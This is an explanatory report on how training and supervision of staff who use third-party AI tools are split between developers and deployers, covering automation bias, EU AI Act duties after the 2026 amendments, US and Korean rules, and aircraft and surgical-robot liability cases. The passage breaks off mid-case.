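# Who trains and supervises the staff who operate AI systems built by one organisation and run by another

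## Who is involved, and what do training and supervision consist of?

Many organisations run artificial intelligence (AI) systems built by others. A bank buys a tool that scores loan applications, a hospital licenses software that marks suspicious areas on scans, and a local council subscribes to a service that turns recorded conversations into case notes. Employees act on the output by refusing a loan, ordering a biopsy or filing a note. Training teaches them what the system does and where it goes wrong. Supervisors continue to watch how they use it, answer their questions and step in when there is a problem.

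When several organisations are behind one tool, it is often unclear which of them should train and supervise the staff who operate it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance checklist for hiring tools that use large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), leaves open who is responsible for human oversight. It suggests the developer, the recruiter or "another designated role".

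### The organisations in the chain

A *developer* builds an AI system and supplies it to others. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority and usually employs the people who work with it. A *contractor* is a firm that may sit between them to configure the system, run it, or supply staff. *Operating staff* use the system's outputs in their daily work, whoever employs them. An *overseer* is someone an organisation assigns to monitor the system and override or stop it when needed.

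The chain can also involve three companies. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by the software trade association BSA, describes a common arrangement in which one company trains a general-purpose model, a second builds it into an application, and a third uses the application in its own business. Transcription tools used in British social work follow a similar pattern. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute on these tools, which are built on general-purpose models. Software firms sell them to councils, and social workers use them to write up their visits. In 2025, 85 local authorities were using the same tool.

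*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists six main categories of actor in the definitions of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Two of them matter most for training. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of those definitions, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. That is close to a developer. The Act's "deployer" is much the same as a deployer here. The Act uses "operator" for all the companies in the chain, while many writers on oversight use it for the person at the screen.

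One organisation can be both developer and deployer. BSA's example is a cybersecurity company that writes monitoring software and runs it on its own network. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag benefit advance requests that look fraudulent. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its public record of the tool, DWP answered "No" to the question about third-party involvement, so it holds both roles. Under the EU definition, even a body that hires a firm to write a tool can become the provider if it runs the tool under its own name.

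Operating staff, too, may come from more than one organisation. DWP also runs a programme that re-checks existing benefit claims. Its target was 5,930 full-time-equivalent reviewers by March 2025, a mix of its own staff and agents from the outsourcing company TP, according to *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the charity CPAG, explains that cases reach those reviewers through automation and data matching, so the programme is a precedent for mixed staffing but not for the use of AI flags.

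### An invented example: the benefits office

In this invented example, a benefits office pays housing support to several thousand households. It has bought a tool that reads claims and flags those that may be fraudulent. A software company built the tool on a general-purpose language model, which it rents from another firm. A consultancy connected the tool to the office's records and chose the score above which the tool flags a claim. Twenty reviewers look at the flagged claims and decide whether to pay, ask for documents or stop the money. Twelve of them work for the office. The other eight come from a staffing agency, which pays them, although a team leader at the office assigns their work.

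Suppose the tool tends to treat an extra payday in a month as hidden income. This affects people paid every four weeks, who get thirteen payslips a year and so have two paydays in one month. The software company saw this pattern in its tests, but the office has never heard of it. Of the two, only the office knows that the largest employer in town is a warehouse that pays everyone every four weeks.

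### Automation bias and human oversight

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. At the benefits office, for example, a reviewer might stop payment on a warehouse worker's flagged claim without opening the payslips, which would have cleared the matter up in a minute.

Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that an outside audit found officers followed the algorithm's recommendation in 95% of cases. This suggests that officers may defer to it too readily but doesn't prove it, because if the algorithm were right 95% of the time, a perfectly alert officer would agree with it about that often. An agreement rate doesn't measure how often officers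 followed the algorithm when it was wrong. The same caution applies to a rule of thumb that an executive at the software company Make offered in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, that reviewers who approve 99% of what an AI system proposes are probably a rubber stamp. They probably are, but a very good system would produce the same figure. Experimenters avoid this problem by deliberately planting wrong outputs.

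*Human oversight* means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct and halt an AI system while it is in use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them. They add that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the control to take it. TechDispatch's definition of an overseer likewise requires proper training and enough authority to override the system.

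An incident at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows how supervision can fail even when staff review an alert correctly. On 20 October 2025, a weapons-detection system from the company Omnilert flagged a student who was holding a bag of crisps. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that the school district's security department reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal did not know about the cancellation and alerted the school's resource officer, who called the county police, and the student was handcuffed at gunpoint, according to AFRO. The school system said afterwards that it would retrain staff, and the state's inspector general for education also called for more training with the technology, The Banner reported.

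### The seven tasks

"Train the staff" sounds like one job. It is easier to see who should do it after splitting it into seven.

General AI literacy training teaches staff things that apply to any tool, such as what a risk score is, why a system can report high confidence and still be wrong about an unusual case, and what harm a wrong output can do. Knowledge of this system's limits is more specific. A reviewer at the benefits office can understand AI well and still not know that the flag misfires on four-weekly pay. TechDispatch recommends that training include a sample of the system's real failures and instruction on how to respond to the common ones.

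Local procedure covers which papers to open when the system produces an output, how to record a disagreement, and how to take a decision back from the system. It also covers which kind of mistake is worse. TechDispatch contrasts a bank, where a false fraud alert annoys a customer, with a breast-cancer screening service, where a missed case can kill. At the benefits office, a false alarm may leave a family without money for rent, while a missed fraud costs public money. How to weigh these harms is a policy question that the software company's test results cannot settle.

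In practice with feedback, staff work through cases with known answers and then learn which ones they got wrong. Ordinary work rarely provides such feedback. A reviewer who wrongly stops a payment may never find out, since the claimant may give up instead of appealing. Assessors can also use cases with known answers to decide whether a reviewer is ready to work with the tool.

Once training ends, someone has to supervise staff day to day by allowing enough time per case, noticing when a reviewer has stopped disagreeing with the tool, and supporting reviewers who do disagree. In Parker's account, some social workers spent a few minutes checking an AI transcript and others spent hours, and nobody had established how much time was enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Advisers had the formal power to override it,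 but they also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Better training alone would not have fixed this, because some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above, according to TechDispatch.

Retraining is for when the system, the rules or the cases change. (Engineers use the same word for refitting a model to new data, and the two kinds are connected, since a refitted model may make different mistakes from the ones staff have learned to expect.)

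In the invented benefits office, the knowledge and the authority for these tasks fall as follows.

| Task | Who has the knowledge | Who has the authority |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | Almost anyone competent to teach it, including outside trainers | The office for its own staff; the agency for its workers, though the office can make it a condition of the work |
| Knowledge of this system's limits | The software company, with parts held by the model firm and the consultancy | The office can make reviewers learn it; the software company controls what it discloses |
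| Local procedure | The office, with the consultancy on what the settings do | The office |
| Practice with feedback | The office has past claims and their outcomes; the software company knows which errors to include | The office, which alone can release the claims and free up the time |
| Assessment | The office on good casework; the software company on the errors a reviewer should catch | The office, which can keep anyone off the tool |
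| Day-to-day supervision | The team leader | The office for daily instructions; the agency for its workers' pay and discipline |
| Retraining | The model firm and the software company learn first of changes to the system; the office learns first of changes in claims | The office |

### Why the split makes the question hard

The office holds most of the authority, but knowledge of the system is split among several parties. According to BSA, developers know how they built a system but generally not how customers use it, integrators know what they changed, and deployers know the use but usually have little direct insight into how the developer trained the tool. BSA concludes that the deployer is generally best placed to bring human oversight into the operation. This conclusion suits BSA's members, who sell software, but the EU's legislators also consider deployers best placed to understand the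 concrete use, and therefore able to spot risks that nobody foresaw during development (AI Act preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 93 Notification and information of persons by the deployer*).

An office can know how its staff use the software without knowing where the software fails. If the office does all the training itself, it will teach procedure well but never mention the problem with four-weekly pay. If the software company does it all, its trainers can explain that weakness, but they cannot order a reviewer to open the payslips, give anyone more time per claim, or discipline a person who ignores the lesson.

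Writing the weakness down and sending the document to the office would only partly solve the problem, although the law relies heavily on documents of this kind. Suppose "irregular pay dates" is one item in a list of forty known limitations. The software company has no reason to put it first because it has never heard of the warehouse, and the office has no reason to single it out because it has never seen the test results. The reviewers need to know that they should check the payslips of warehouse workers before stopping a claim, and nobody can tell them that until people from both organisations share what they know. Developers also do not always know why their own systems fail. After the Kenwood incident, Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it, while the inspector general concluded that the student's hand movement had set off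 the alert.

Having one organisation build and run a system does not close the gap between the people who build it and the people who work with it. DWP built its fraud model and employs the people who review its referrals, yet it does not tell them that a model referred a case or show them a risk rating, and it mixes in a control group of other requests. Its record lists required training as "N/A". The design is sensibly meant to guard against bias, since reviewers cannot defer to a score they never see. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although reviewers rejected the referred requests of both groups at an equivalent rate. For some age groups, more referrals also went together with a lower chance that a referral was correct. Analysts can have the model refitted in response, but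 the design prevents the reviewers, who decide whether a person gets the money, from using these findings, because they do not know which cases the model referred. According to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), the model was still in use and awaiting refitting in April 2026.

Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight may often need several layers, sometimes in different organisations, with one party correcting single outputs as they appear, another looking for patterns across many outputs, and another enforcing rules and contracts. They say each party needs an explicit task. When they wrote down the roles in a hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

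Without that allocation, the work tends to fall to the person at the end of the chain. Parker found social workers assuming full responsibility for transcription tools and catching some serious errors, including false reports of suicidal thoughts. A slight but persistent gender bias in the summaries would be much harder for them to notice, because each document could look right on its own. An executive at the invoicing-software company Basware told ITPro that accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". The agency reviewer at the benefits office is as close to the mistake as anyone, but has neither the software company's test results nor the office's power to change how the tool is used.

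## What does the law require of the developer and of the deployer?

The European Union's AI Act, which legislators partly rewrote in 2026, has detailed rules on who trains and supervises the people who work with AI. For nearly every AI system used at work, developers and deployers both have a light duty to take some steps to improve the *AI literacy* of the people who work for them, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI with awareness of its limits and risks. Much heavier duties apply only to *high-risk systems*, such as those used in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. The developer of a high-risk system has to make it possible for people to oversee the system and supply a document that explains how, and the deployer has to put suitable people in charge of it.

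The European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that legislators softened the literacy duty but left the main high-risk duties on training and oversight as they were, apart from postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of what follows on high-risk systems is therefore not yet binding.

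### What the developer must do

Under Article 9, the developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as the system exists. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that it can reasonably expect. Article 9(5) requires the developer to design out these risks as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give deployers the necessary information and, "where appropriate", training.

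The Act does not define "where appropriate", but the same paragraph hints at its meaning by requiring the developer to consider how much knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have, and the setting in which the deployer will probably use the system. A company that sells a scan-reading tool to radiologists can assume much more knowledge and training than one that sells a fraud-flagging tool to small councils, so the second company has a weaker case for sending only a manual.

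Article 9(3) limits the developer's risk-management duties to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. If reviewers accept the system's flags without checking them properly because each has sixty claims to clear by the evening, the software company can do little about it, and the Act leaves the problem mostly to the employer.

Article 13 requires the developer to give deployers *instructions for use*. These must state what the system is for, the accuracy measured in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may lower that accuracy. They must also describe the oversight measures, give deployers what they need to interpret the output and, where appropriate, report how the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, which is hard to achieve at once for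 a tool with dozens of known limitations.

Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that people can effectively oversee it, which includes enabling overseers to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Under Article 14(3), the developer may use either or both of two kinds of oversight measure. The developer can build measures into the product, such as a screen that shows the reasons for a flag or a button that halts the system. It can also identify measures before the sale for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that someone must open the original documents before acting on a flag.

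As a result, the developer writes much of the oversight plan for a workplace it may never have visited. The deployer receives it in the instructions for use and has to follow it. This works well if the developer has considered how the deployer's staff work day to day. If the developer has built in a stop button and identified nothing for the deployer to do, the deployer still has to appoint overseers but has little to tell them.

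Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if legislators consider it disproportionate there.

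### What the deployer must do

The deployer's main duties are in Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces in full. A deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the system according to the instructions. It must also assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It may organise its own staff and resources as it likes, provided that it carries out the oversight measures the developer has indicated.

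That sentence lists authority and support as well as training. An employer that discouraged staff from overriding a high-risk system, as some managers in the Polish job centres did with their own system, would therefore have trouble showing that its overseers had the necessary support, even if they were well trained.

Article 26 sets no training hours, syllabus or certificate, and it does not specify who should teach. It requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who already have the necessary training, so a deployer could comply by hiring experienced overseers as well as by running courses. The training requirement covers only the people assigned to oversight. In a small office these may be the same people who use the output every day, but in a large one, three trained overseers may oversee the work of two hundred operating staff, to whom only the Act's lighter literacy duty applies.

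Several other duties in Article 26 depend on staff who know what to look for. The deployer must monitor the system using the instructions. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer or distributor and the national authority, and stop using the system. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the purpose. It must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

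Article 27 also requires most public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must describe the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific harms they may suffer, and how the body will carry out human oversight. The body must send the results to the national authority. Private firms that provide public services have the same duty, as do some deployers in credit and insurance.

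A deployer or contractor can also become the developer in law. Under Article 25, this happens if they put their own name on a high-risk system, modify it substantially, or give an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The new developer takes over the duties on risk management, instructions and oversight design. The original developer must cooperate, including by telling the new one about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2026 law made it possible to fine a developer that breaches this duty to cooperate.

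### AI literacy before and after July 2026

Article 4 applies to both developers and deployers, and it covers ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones. Legislators replaced its text in 2026.

| | From 2 February 2025 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developers and deployers | The same |
| Whose literacy | Their staff, and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf | The same |
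| What they must do | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level, "to their best extent" | Take measures to support its development |
| Level required | "Sufficient", without a definition | No specific level for any individual |
| What they must consider | People's knowledge and training, the context of use, and those on whom they use the system | The same |
| Role of public authorities | None in the article | The Commission and member states must help, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

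The change is real but smaller than the table may suggest. The old text already required only effort, since "to their best extent" did not require every employee to reach the level. *EU AI Act Article 4*, a guide for freelancers (Clemens, 2026), reports the view that a duty to achieve a result became a duty to make an effort, which overstates the change. The new text drops the standard for judging that effort. An inspector could once ask whether an employer's measures aimed at enough knowledge for the job, but can now ask only whether the employer took measures that support learning and whether these took account of the staff, the setting and the people affected.

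Those factors still matter to some degree. A bank that gives the same one-hour video on chatbots to its marketing team and its loan officers has taken a measure, but has hardly taken account of the context in which the loan officers use AI. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from before the amendment, also warned that relying on a system's instructions for use may not be enough. That advice remains sensible, although it interpreted a stricter version of the law.

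Cabral (2025) also argued that Article 4 cannot apply at all, because it depends on the Act's definition of AI literacy and that definition cannot apply to it. The definition does fit awkwardly, since it covers skills that allow "providers, deployers and affected persons" to make informed use of AI, while Article 4 is about employees, who are usually none of these. But legislators evidently meant Article 4 to work, because in 2026 they rewrote it as a binding duty and left the definition unchanged.

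### What each side wanted

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had wanted to go further and take the duty off companies. Inside Privacy's legal blog post *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the Commission's plan to replace the binding requirement with a framework in which it and member states would encourage AI literacy. The Council, which represents the national governments, largely kept the Commission's proposal in the position it agreed on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

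On the other side, the board of national data protection authorities and the data protection watchdog for the EU's own institutions recommended in January 2026 keeping a duty on developers and deployers to ensure their staff's AI literacy (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Parliament restored the mandatory duty in its version. The law firm A&O Shearman called this "a genuine split" between a binding duty and soft encouragement. On 16 June, the agreed text replaced Parliament's March amendments (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

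Parliament got its binding duty on employers, while the Commission and Council got a weaker standard and a supporting role for governments. The European Union's legislators explained in recital 8, part of the law's explanatory preamble, that strict obligations do not suit every kind of company and create an additional burden, particularly for smaller ones. They referred to "data" on that burden but gave no figures, so a reader cannot tell how large it was or how much of it came from the law rather than from consultants selling courses.

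The Commission's original plan makes sense for small firms, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its adverts does not need a training department. Its weakness is that governments can offer only general help. They can explain what a risk score is, but they do not know which tool a particular council bought or how its staff use it. If employers have no duty to teach staff about the tools they use, no public programme will do it for them. The final text at least leaves the duty with the organisations that can carry it out.

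### What applies now and what has to wait

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would apply the rules. They feared that complying without either would be expensive for companies. The final law contains the fixed dates that the Council proposed.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 4 on AI literacy starts to apply |
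| 27 July 2026 | The softer wording of Article 4 replaces the old one |
| 2 August 2026 | The authorities start enforcing the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

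The last row comes from a transitional rule, Article 111(2). If a developer put a high-risk system on the market before the high-risk duties begin, those duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, so a company could sell further copies years later under the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline. A bank could keep using an old, unchanged scoring tool without ever having to appoint trained overseers under Article 26, although Article 4, which already applies, gives its staff some protection.

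The developer's duties may also become lighter for some products. By August 2027 the Commission must decide where existing product-safety law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act. It may then limit the Act's requirements there, including the developer's duties on risk management, instructions and oversight design. Article 26 is not among the provisions it may limit, so the deployer must still appoint competent overseers.

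The 2026 law moved AI in machines, such as the safety component of an industrial robot, out of the AI Act's ordinary high-risk rules and into the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements for manufacturers to that regulation by August 2028. The provisions it must carry over from the AI Act include those on instructions and oversight design but not Article 26, which covers deployers. A factory owner's duty to train the people around such a robot will therefore come from workplace safety law and other general rules.

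### How authorities enforce Article 4

No authority enforced Article 4 in its first eighteen months. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reported in 2025 that the national market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, would begin supervising it only in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date its AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act. The softer wording had taken effect six days earlier, so no authority enforced the "sufficient level" standard while it was in force.

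The Act sets maximum fines for many breaches, but Cabral noted that the paragraphs listing them do not mention Article 4. Some training vendors have suggested otherwise, warning of €35 million fines. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act*, itself a vendor's page, explains that this figure applies only to practices the Act bans outright. Breaching Article 26 will be much more expensive than breaching Article 4, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover once the article applies.

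Article 4 is binding even though the Act's list of fines does not mention it. Article 99(1) requires each member state to set penalties for any breach of the Act, which can include fines, warnings and other measures. An employer that neglects staff training may therefore risk a fine in one country and a warning letter in another. Clemens quotes the Commission's updated guidance of 27 July 2026, under which national authorities can penalise breaches of Article 4 and are more likely to act when they can trace an incident to a lack of training. Organisations need no certificate and can keep an internal record of the training and guidance they have given. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, is the responsible authority.

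Some companies do face a fine set at EU level. The 2026 law gave the AI Office sole charge of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. The AI Office can fine these companies for breaching any applicable provision, up to the same ceiling as for Article 26. Read literally, this includes Article 4. A large AI company could therefore face a heavier penalty for neglecting AI literacy among the staff who run its own chatbot than a hospital would for neglecting it among its doctors. The AI Office has this power over deployers only when they are also the developer or belong to the developer's group. Other deployers answer to their national authority.

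Fines go into public funds. Whether a person harmed by an untrained employee's decision can recover a loss depends on liability law, including the EU's rules on defective products.

### The United States and South Korea

US federal agencies work under a training rule that resembles Article 26, although it comes from the White House's Office of Management and Budget and not from Congress. The office issued the rule in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, which is strictest about "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency that uses such a system must follow minimum practices, including adequate training and assessment for the people who operate it, human oversight, and a way for those affected to appeal. Agencies had a year to put the practices in place. After that they were to stop using any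 system that fell short, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

The memorandum covers far fewer organisations than the EU Act because it does not apply to private employers or state governments. It also imposes no direct duty on developers, so an agency that needs test results or a training session from its supplier has to ask for them in the contract. For the agencies it covers, though, the memorandum is clearer than Article 26 about who needs training, because it covers the people who operate the system, not only those the agency names as overseers.

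Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, set duties for both developers and deployers, aimed mainly at discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and lending. Developers had to tell deployers how to use a system, how not to use it, and how a person should monitor it when it contributes to an important decision. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact, but had no separate duty to train staff. Legislators first set the law to start in February 2026, then moved the date to 30 June 2026, and the dispute over rewriting it continued. The 2024 text therefore shows how the state set out to divide the work, but it may not reflect what a Colorado employer must do in December 2026, which depends on the current statute.

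South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its duties fall on "AI business operators", which include companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services built on it. For high-impact AI, these companies must arrange for people to manage and supervise the system, adopt a risk management plan and take measures to protect users. An organisation that only uses a finished tool in its own work generally counts as a user and does not have these duties. Korea therefore makes suppliers mainly responsible for supervision, while the EU requires the supplier to design the system for supervision and the employer to provide the staff. The Korean government said it would not generally impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine of 30 million won is small compared with the EU's.

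### The benefits office under the EU rules

Suppose that the invented benefits office is in an EU country. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or whether to reduce or stop those benefits. A developer can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles individual people. A tool that scores each household's claim for signs of fraud very probably does that.

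The software company is the developer and the office is the deployer. The firm that rents out the language model is a supplier, and under the high-risk rules it and the software company must agree in writing on the information and technical access the software company needs. The consultancy's role depends on what it changed. Setting the score above which the tool flags a claim is ordinary configuration if the software company planned for customers to do so. If the consultancy changed the tool in a way the software company did not foresee, and the change affected the tool's compliance with the Act, the consultancy could legally become the developer, with all of a developer's duties.

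For now, only the literacy duty in Article 4 applies to the reviewers' training. The office must support the AI literacy of the twelve reviewers it employs and the eight from the agency, because they use the tool on its behalf. An online course on what AI is would count as a measure, but a weak one, because the office has to consider where it uses the tool and on whom, and such a course covers neither.

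The software company also has an Article 4 duty, but it covers the company's own staff and anyone who uses AI systems on its behalf. The reviewers use the tool on behalf of the office, so Article 4 does not oblige the software company to teach them anything or to tell the office that an extra payday sets off the flag. Until the high-risk rules apply, the office has to get that information through its contract or by asking.

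The tool is already in use, so the office and the software company have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the high-risk rules, unless a significant change to the tool's design after 2 December 2027 brings the duties forward. The Act does not settle whether refitting the model on new claims is such a change, and a developer that wants more time has a reason to call each update minor.

Once the rules apply, the software company will have to correct the payday fault as far as is technically feasible, because it knows about the fault from its tests. If some wrong flags remain, the instructions must describe the circumstances that cause them. Even without having heard of the warehouse, the company can write that the tool may mistake an extra payday for hidden income, and that reviewers should open the payslips before they stop a payment on that ground. The payslip check would be an oversight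 measure of the kind that Article 14(3) leaves to the deployer, and the office would have to follow it. Whether the company must also hold a training session depends on the words "where appropriate". The case for training is fairly strong, because the office's reviewers are not technical specialists and a wrong flag can leave a family unable to pay its rent.

The office would then have to appoint overseers who are trained, can overrule the tool and have the support to do so. The team leader is an obvious choice, provided someone has explained the tool to them first. If reviewers notice that the tool keeps flagging the households of warehouse workers, the office would have to treat this as part of its monitoring and decide whether to suspend the tool and warn the software company and the authority.

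The missing knowledge may come together in the office's impact assessment. Its author has to list the groups that the tool is likely to affect and take the software company's information into account. Someone who knows how the warehouse pays its workers would see the connection on reading the line about extra paydays. But the Act does not require the author to know this, and the finished assessment goes to the national authority, not to the software company or the reviewers.

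## Must a developer teach people to use its system, or only warn them?

The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to train deployers "where appropriate", which leaves the difficult cases open. American courts have decided similar cases that did not involve AI, in which a company knows its machine's dangers and a user may not. In 2012 Minnesota's highest court ruled that an aircraft maker had to warn and instruct its customers but did not have to train them. In 2017 Washington State's highest court ruled that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the surgeon who used it.

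### Warning and training

Under US product law, manufacturers and sellers have a *duty to warn*. In Minnesota, they must give foreseeable users adequate instructions for safe use and warn them of the dangers of misuse. An adequate warning must attract the attention of the people the product could harm, explain how the injury happens, and tell them how to avoid it.

A *duty to train* would go further than a duty to warn, which a manufacturer meets once clear and accurate information reaches the user. Flight instructors speak of training to proficiency, which means continuing until the pilot can repeat a manoeuvre reliably. A manufacturer held to that standard would not have met its duty until the user could perform the task. At the invented benefits office, a note telling reviewers about the payday fault and the payslip check is a warning with an instruction. Training would mean having each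 reviewer work through old claims until they reliably catch the wrong flags.

### The missing flight lesson

In December 2002 Gary Prokop, an amateur pilot, bought a Cirrus SR22. It was faster and more sophisticated than his old Cessna and, unlike the Cessna, had an autopilot. Prokop's licence allowed him to fly only when he could see the ground. Pilots who fly into cloud or darkness can quickly lose their sense of which way the plane is moving, which is a leading cause of small-plane crashes. In an SR22, the correct response is to switch on the autopilot.

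The price of the plane included two days of training for new owners. Cirrus had previously run the course itself, but by then it had contracted the work to the University of North Dakota Aerospace Foundation (UNDAF), a non-profit separate from the university. The syllabus included Flight Lesson 4a, in which the pilot wears a hood that blocks the view outside, switches on the autopilot and turns the plane around. Prokop's instructor ticked off most of the manoeuvres but none in Lesson 4a. The instructor testified to having taught the lesson and failed to record it, but Prokop's log books did not confirm this.

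On 18 January 2003 Prokop took off before dawn in poor weather with a friend, James Kosak, to watch their sons play hockey. According to an expert witness, he became disoriented and never switched on the autopilot. The plane crashed and both men died. A jury found Cirrus and UNDAF each 37.5% at fault and Prokop 25%, and set total damages at $19.4 million.

An appeal court threw out the verdict, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Glorvigen v. Cirrus Design Corporation* (2012). The vote was four to two, according to Product Law Perspective's *Are Aircraft Sellers Liable in Tort for Failure to Train* (2013). The majority reasoned that Cirrus had already given Prokop the content of Lesson 4a in two handbooks, training manual diagrams and slides shown during a ground lesson. The families argued that nobody could learn the manoeuvre from the written material, not that it was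 wrong or incomplete. The majority replied that the duty to warn had never required more than accurate and thorough instructions, and that the families had cited no case in which a court made a supplier provide training.

Cirrus had also promised the lesson, and someone who voluntarily takes on a task can acquire a legal duty to do it carefully. The majority held that this rule did not help the families, because Cirrus's obligation to give the lesson came only from the sales contract. In Minnesota, breaking a purely contractual promise does not support a claim in *tort*, the branch of law under which injured people claim damages for negligence.

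Justice Paul Anderson dissented. He wrote that everyone agreed Cirrus had a duty to warn, so the remaining question was whether its warning was adequate, which was for the jury to decide. The jurors had heard UNDAF's own director of transition training testify that pilots had to practise this manoeuvre in the air for the training to work. During argument, Cirrus's side had suggested that a ruling for the families would force even makers of coffee pots to train their customers. Anderson called the comparison absurd, since reasonable care depends on how dangerous the product is. He also pointed out that taxi passengers and medical patients have contracts too, and can still sue a careless driver or doctor for negligence.

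The majority had good reason to treat a general duty to train as new law, but its treatment of the promise is harder to defend. Under the ruling, a company that sells safety training and leaves out the vital part faces no more liability in tort than a company that never offered any. A claim for breach of contract might recover little more than the price of the course, and Kosak, the passenger, had no contract with Cirrus. A household would likewise have no contract with the software company if the benefits office stopped its payment because the company had skipped a promised session for reviewers.

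### Why the trainer was not liable

The state's highest court did not rule on UNDAF's liability, because deciding that Cirrus owed no duty was enough to end the case. The Minnesota Court of Appeals had protected both companies for a separate reason, the *educational malpractice* doctrine, under which courts refuse claims that a school taught someone badly. Judges would otherwise have to assess teaching methods, and it is hard to tell whether a student failed because of the teacher or because of their own attitude and background. A student can still sue over fraud, misrepresentation or a specific broken promise. The Court of Appeals decided that Cirrus, though not a school, had taken on an educational role by offering the course.

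Judge Klaphake, who dissented, objected that neither company was an educational institution. He also thought the doctrine did not fit the complaint, because the families claimed that nobody had taught Lesson 4a, not that the instructor had taught it badly. A jury can decide whether a lesson was taught without any theory of education. The trial judge had worried that the doctrine would give trainers almost total immunity from negligence claims, even when they left out lessons they themselves considered necessary.

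Neither family had sued UNDAF, which joined the case as a defendant because its indemnity agreement with Cirrus might have required it to cover Cirrus's losses. A firm that trains staff to use AI could rely on the same doctrine in a state that follows the Court of Appeals, so its customers have good reason to list in the contract exactly what each person must practise.

### The surgical robot

Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical was about who should receive a warning. In September 2008 a surgeon, Scott Bildsten, removed Fred Taylor's prostate using the da Vinci System, a robot that a surgeon controls remotely. Harrison Medical Center, which owned the robot, had cleared Bildsten to use it after two supervised operations, the number the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, required. Other hospitals in the state required three or four. Experts testified that surgeons do not become confident with the robot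 until they have done 150 to 250 procedures.

Taylor was the first patient Bildsten operated on without supervision. Intuitive had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30, to avoid anyone who had had lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three lower abdominal operations. Because of his weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply. The operation tore Taylor's rectal wall and left him with severe complications. He died about four years later.

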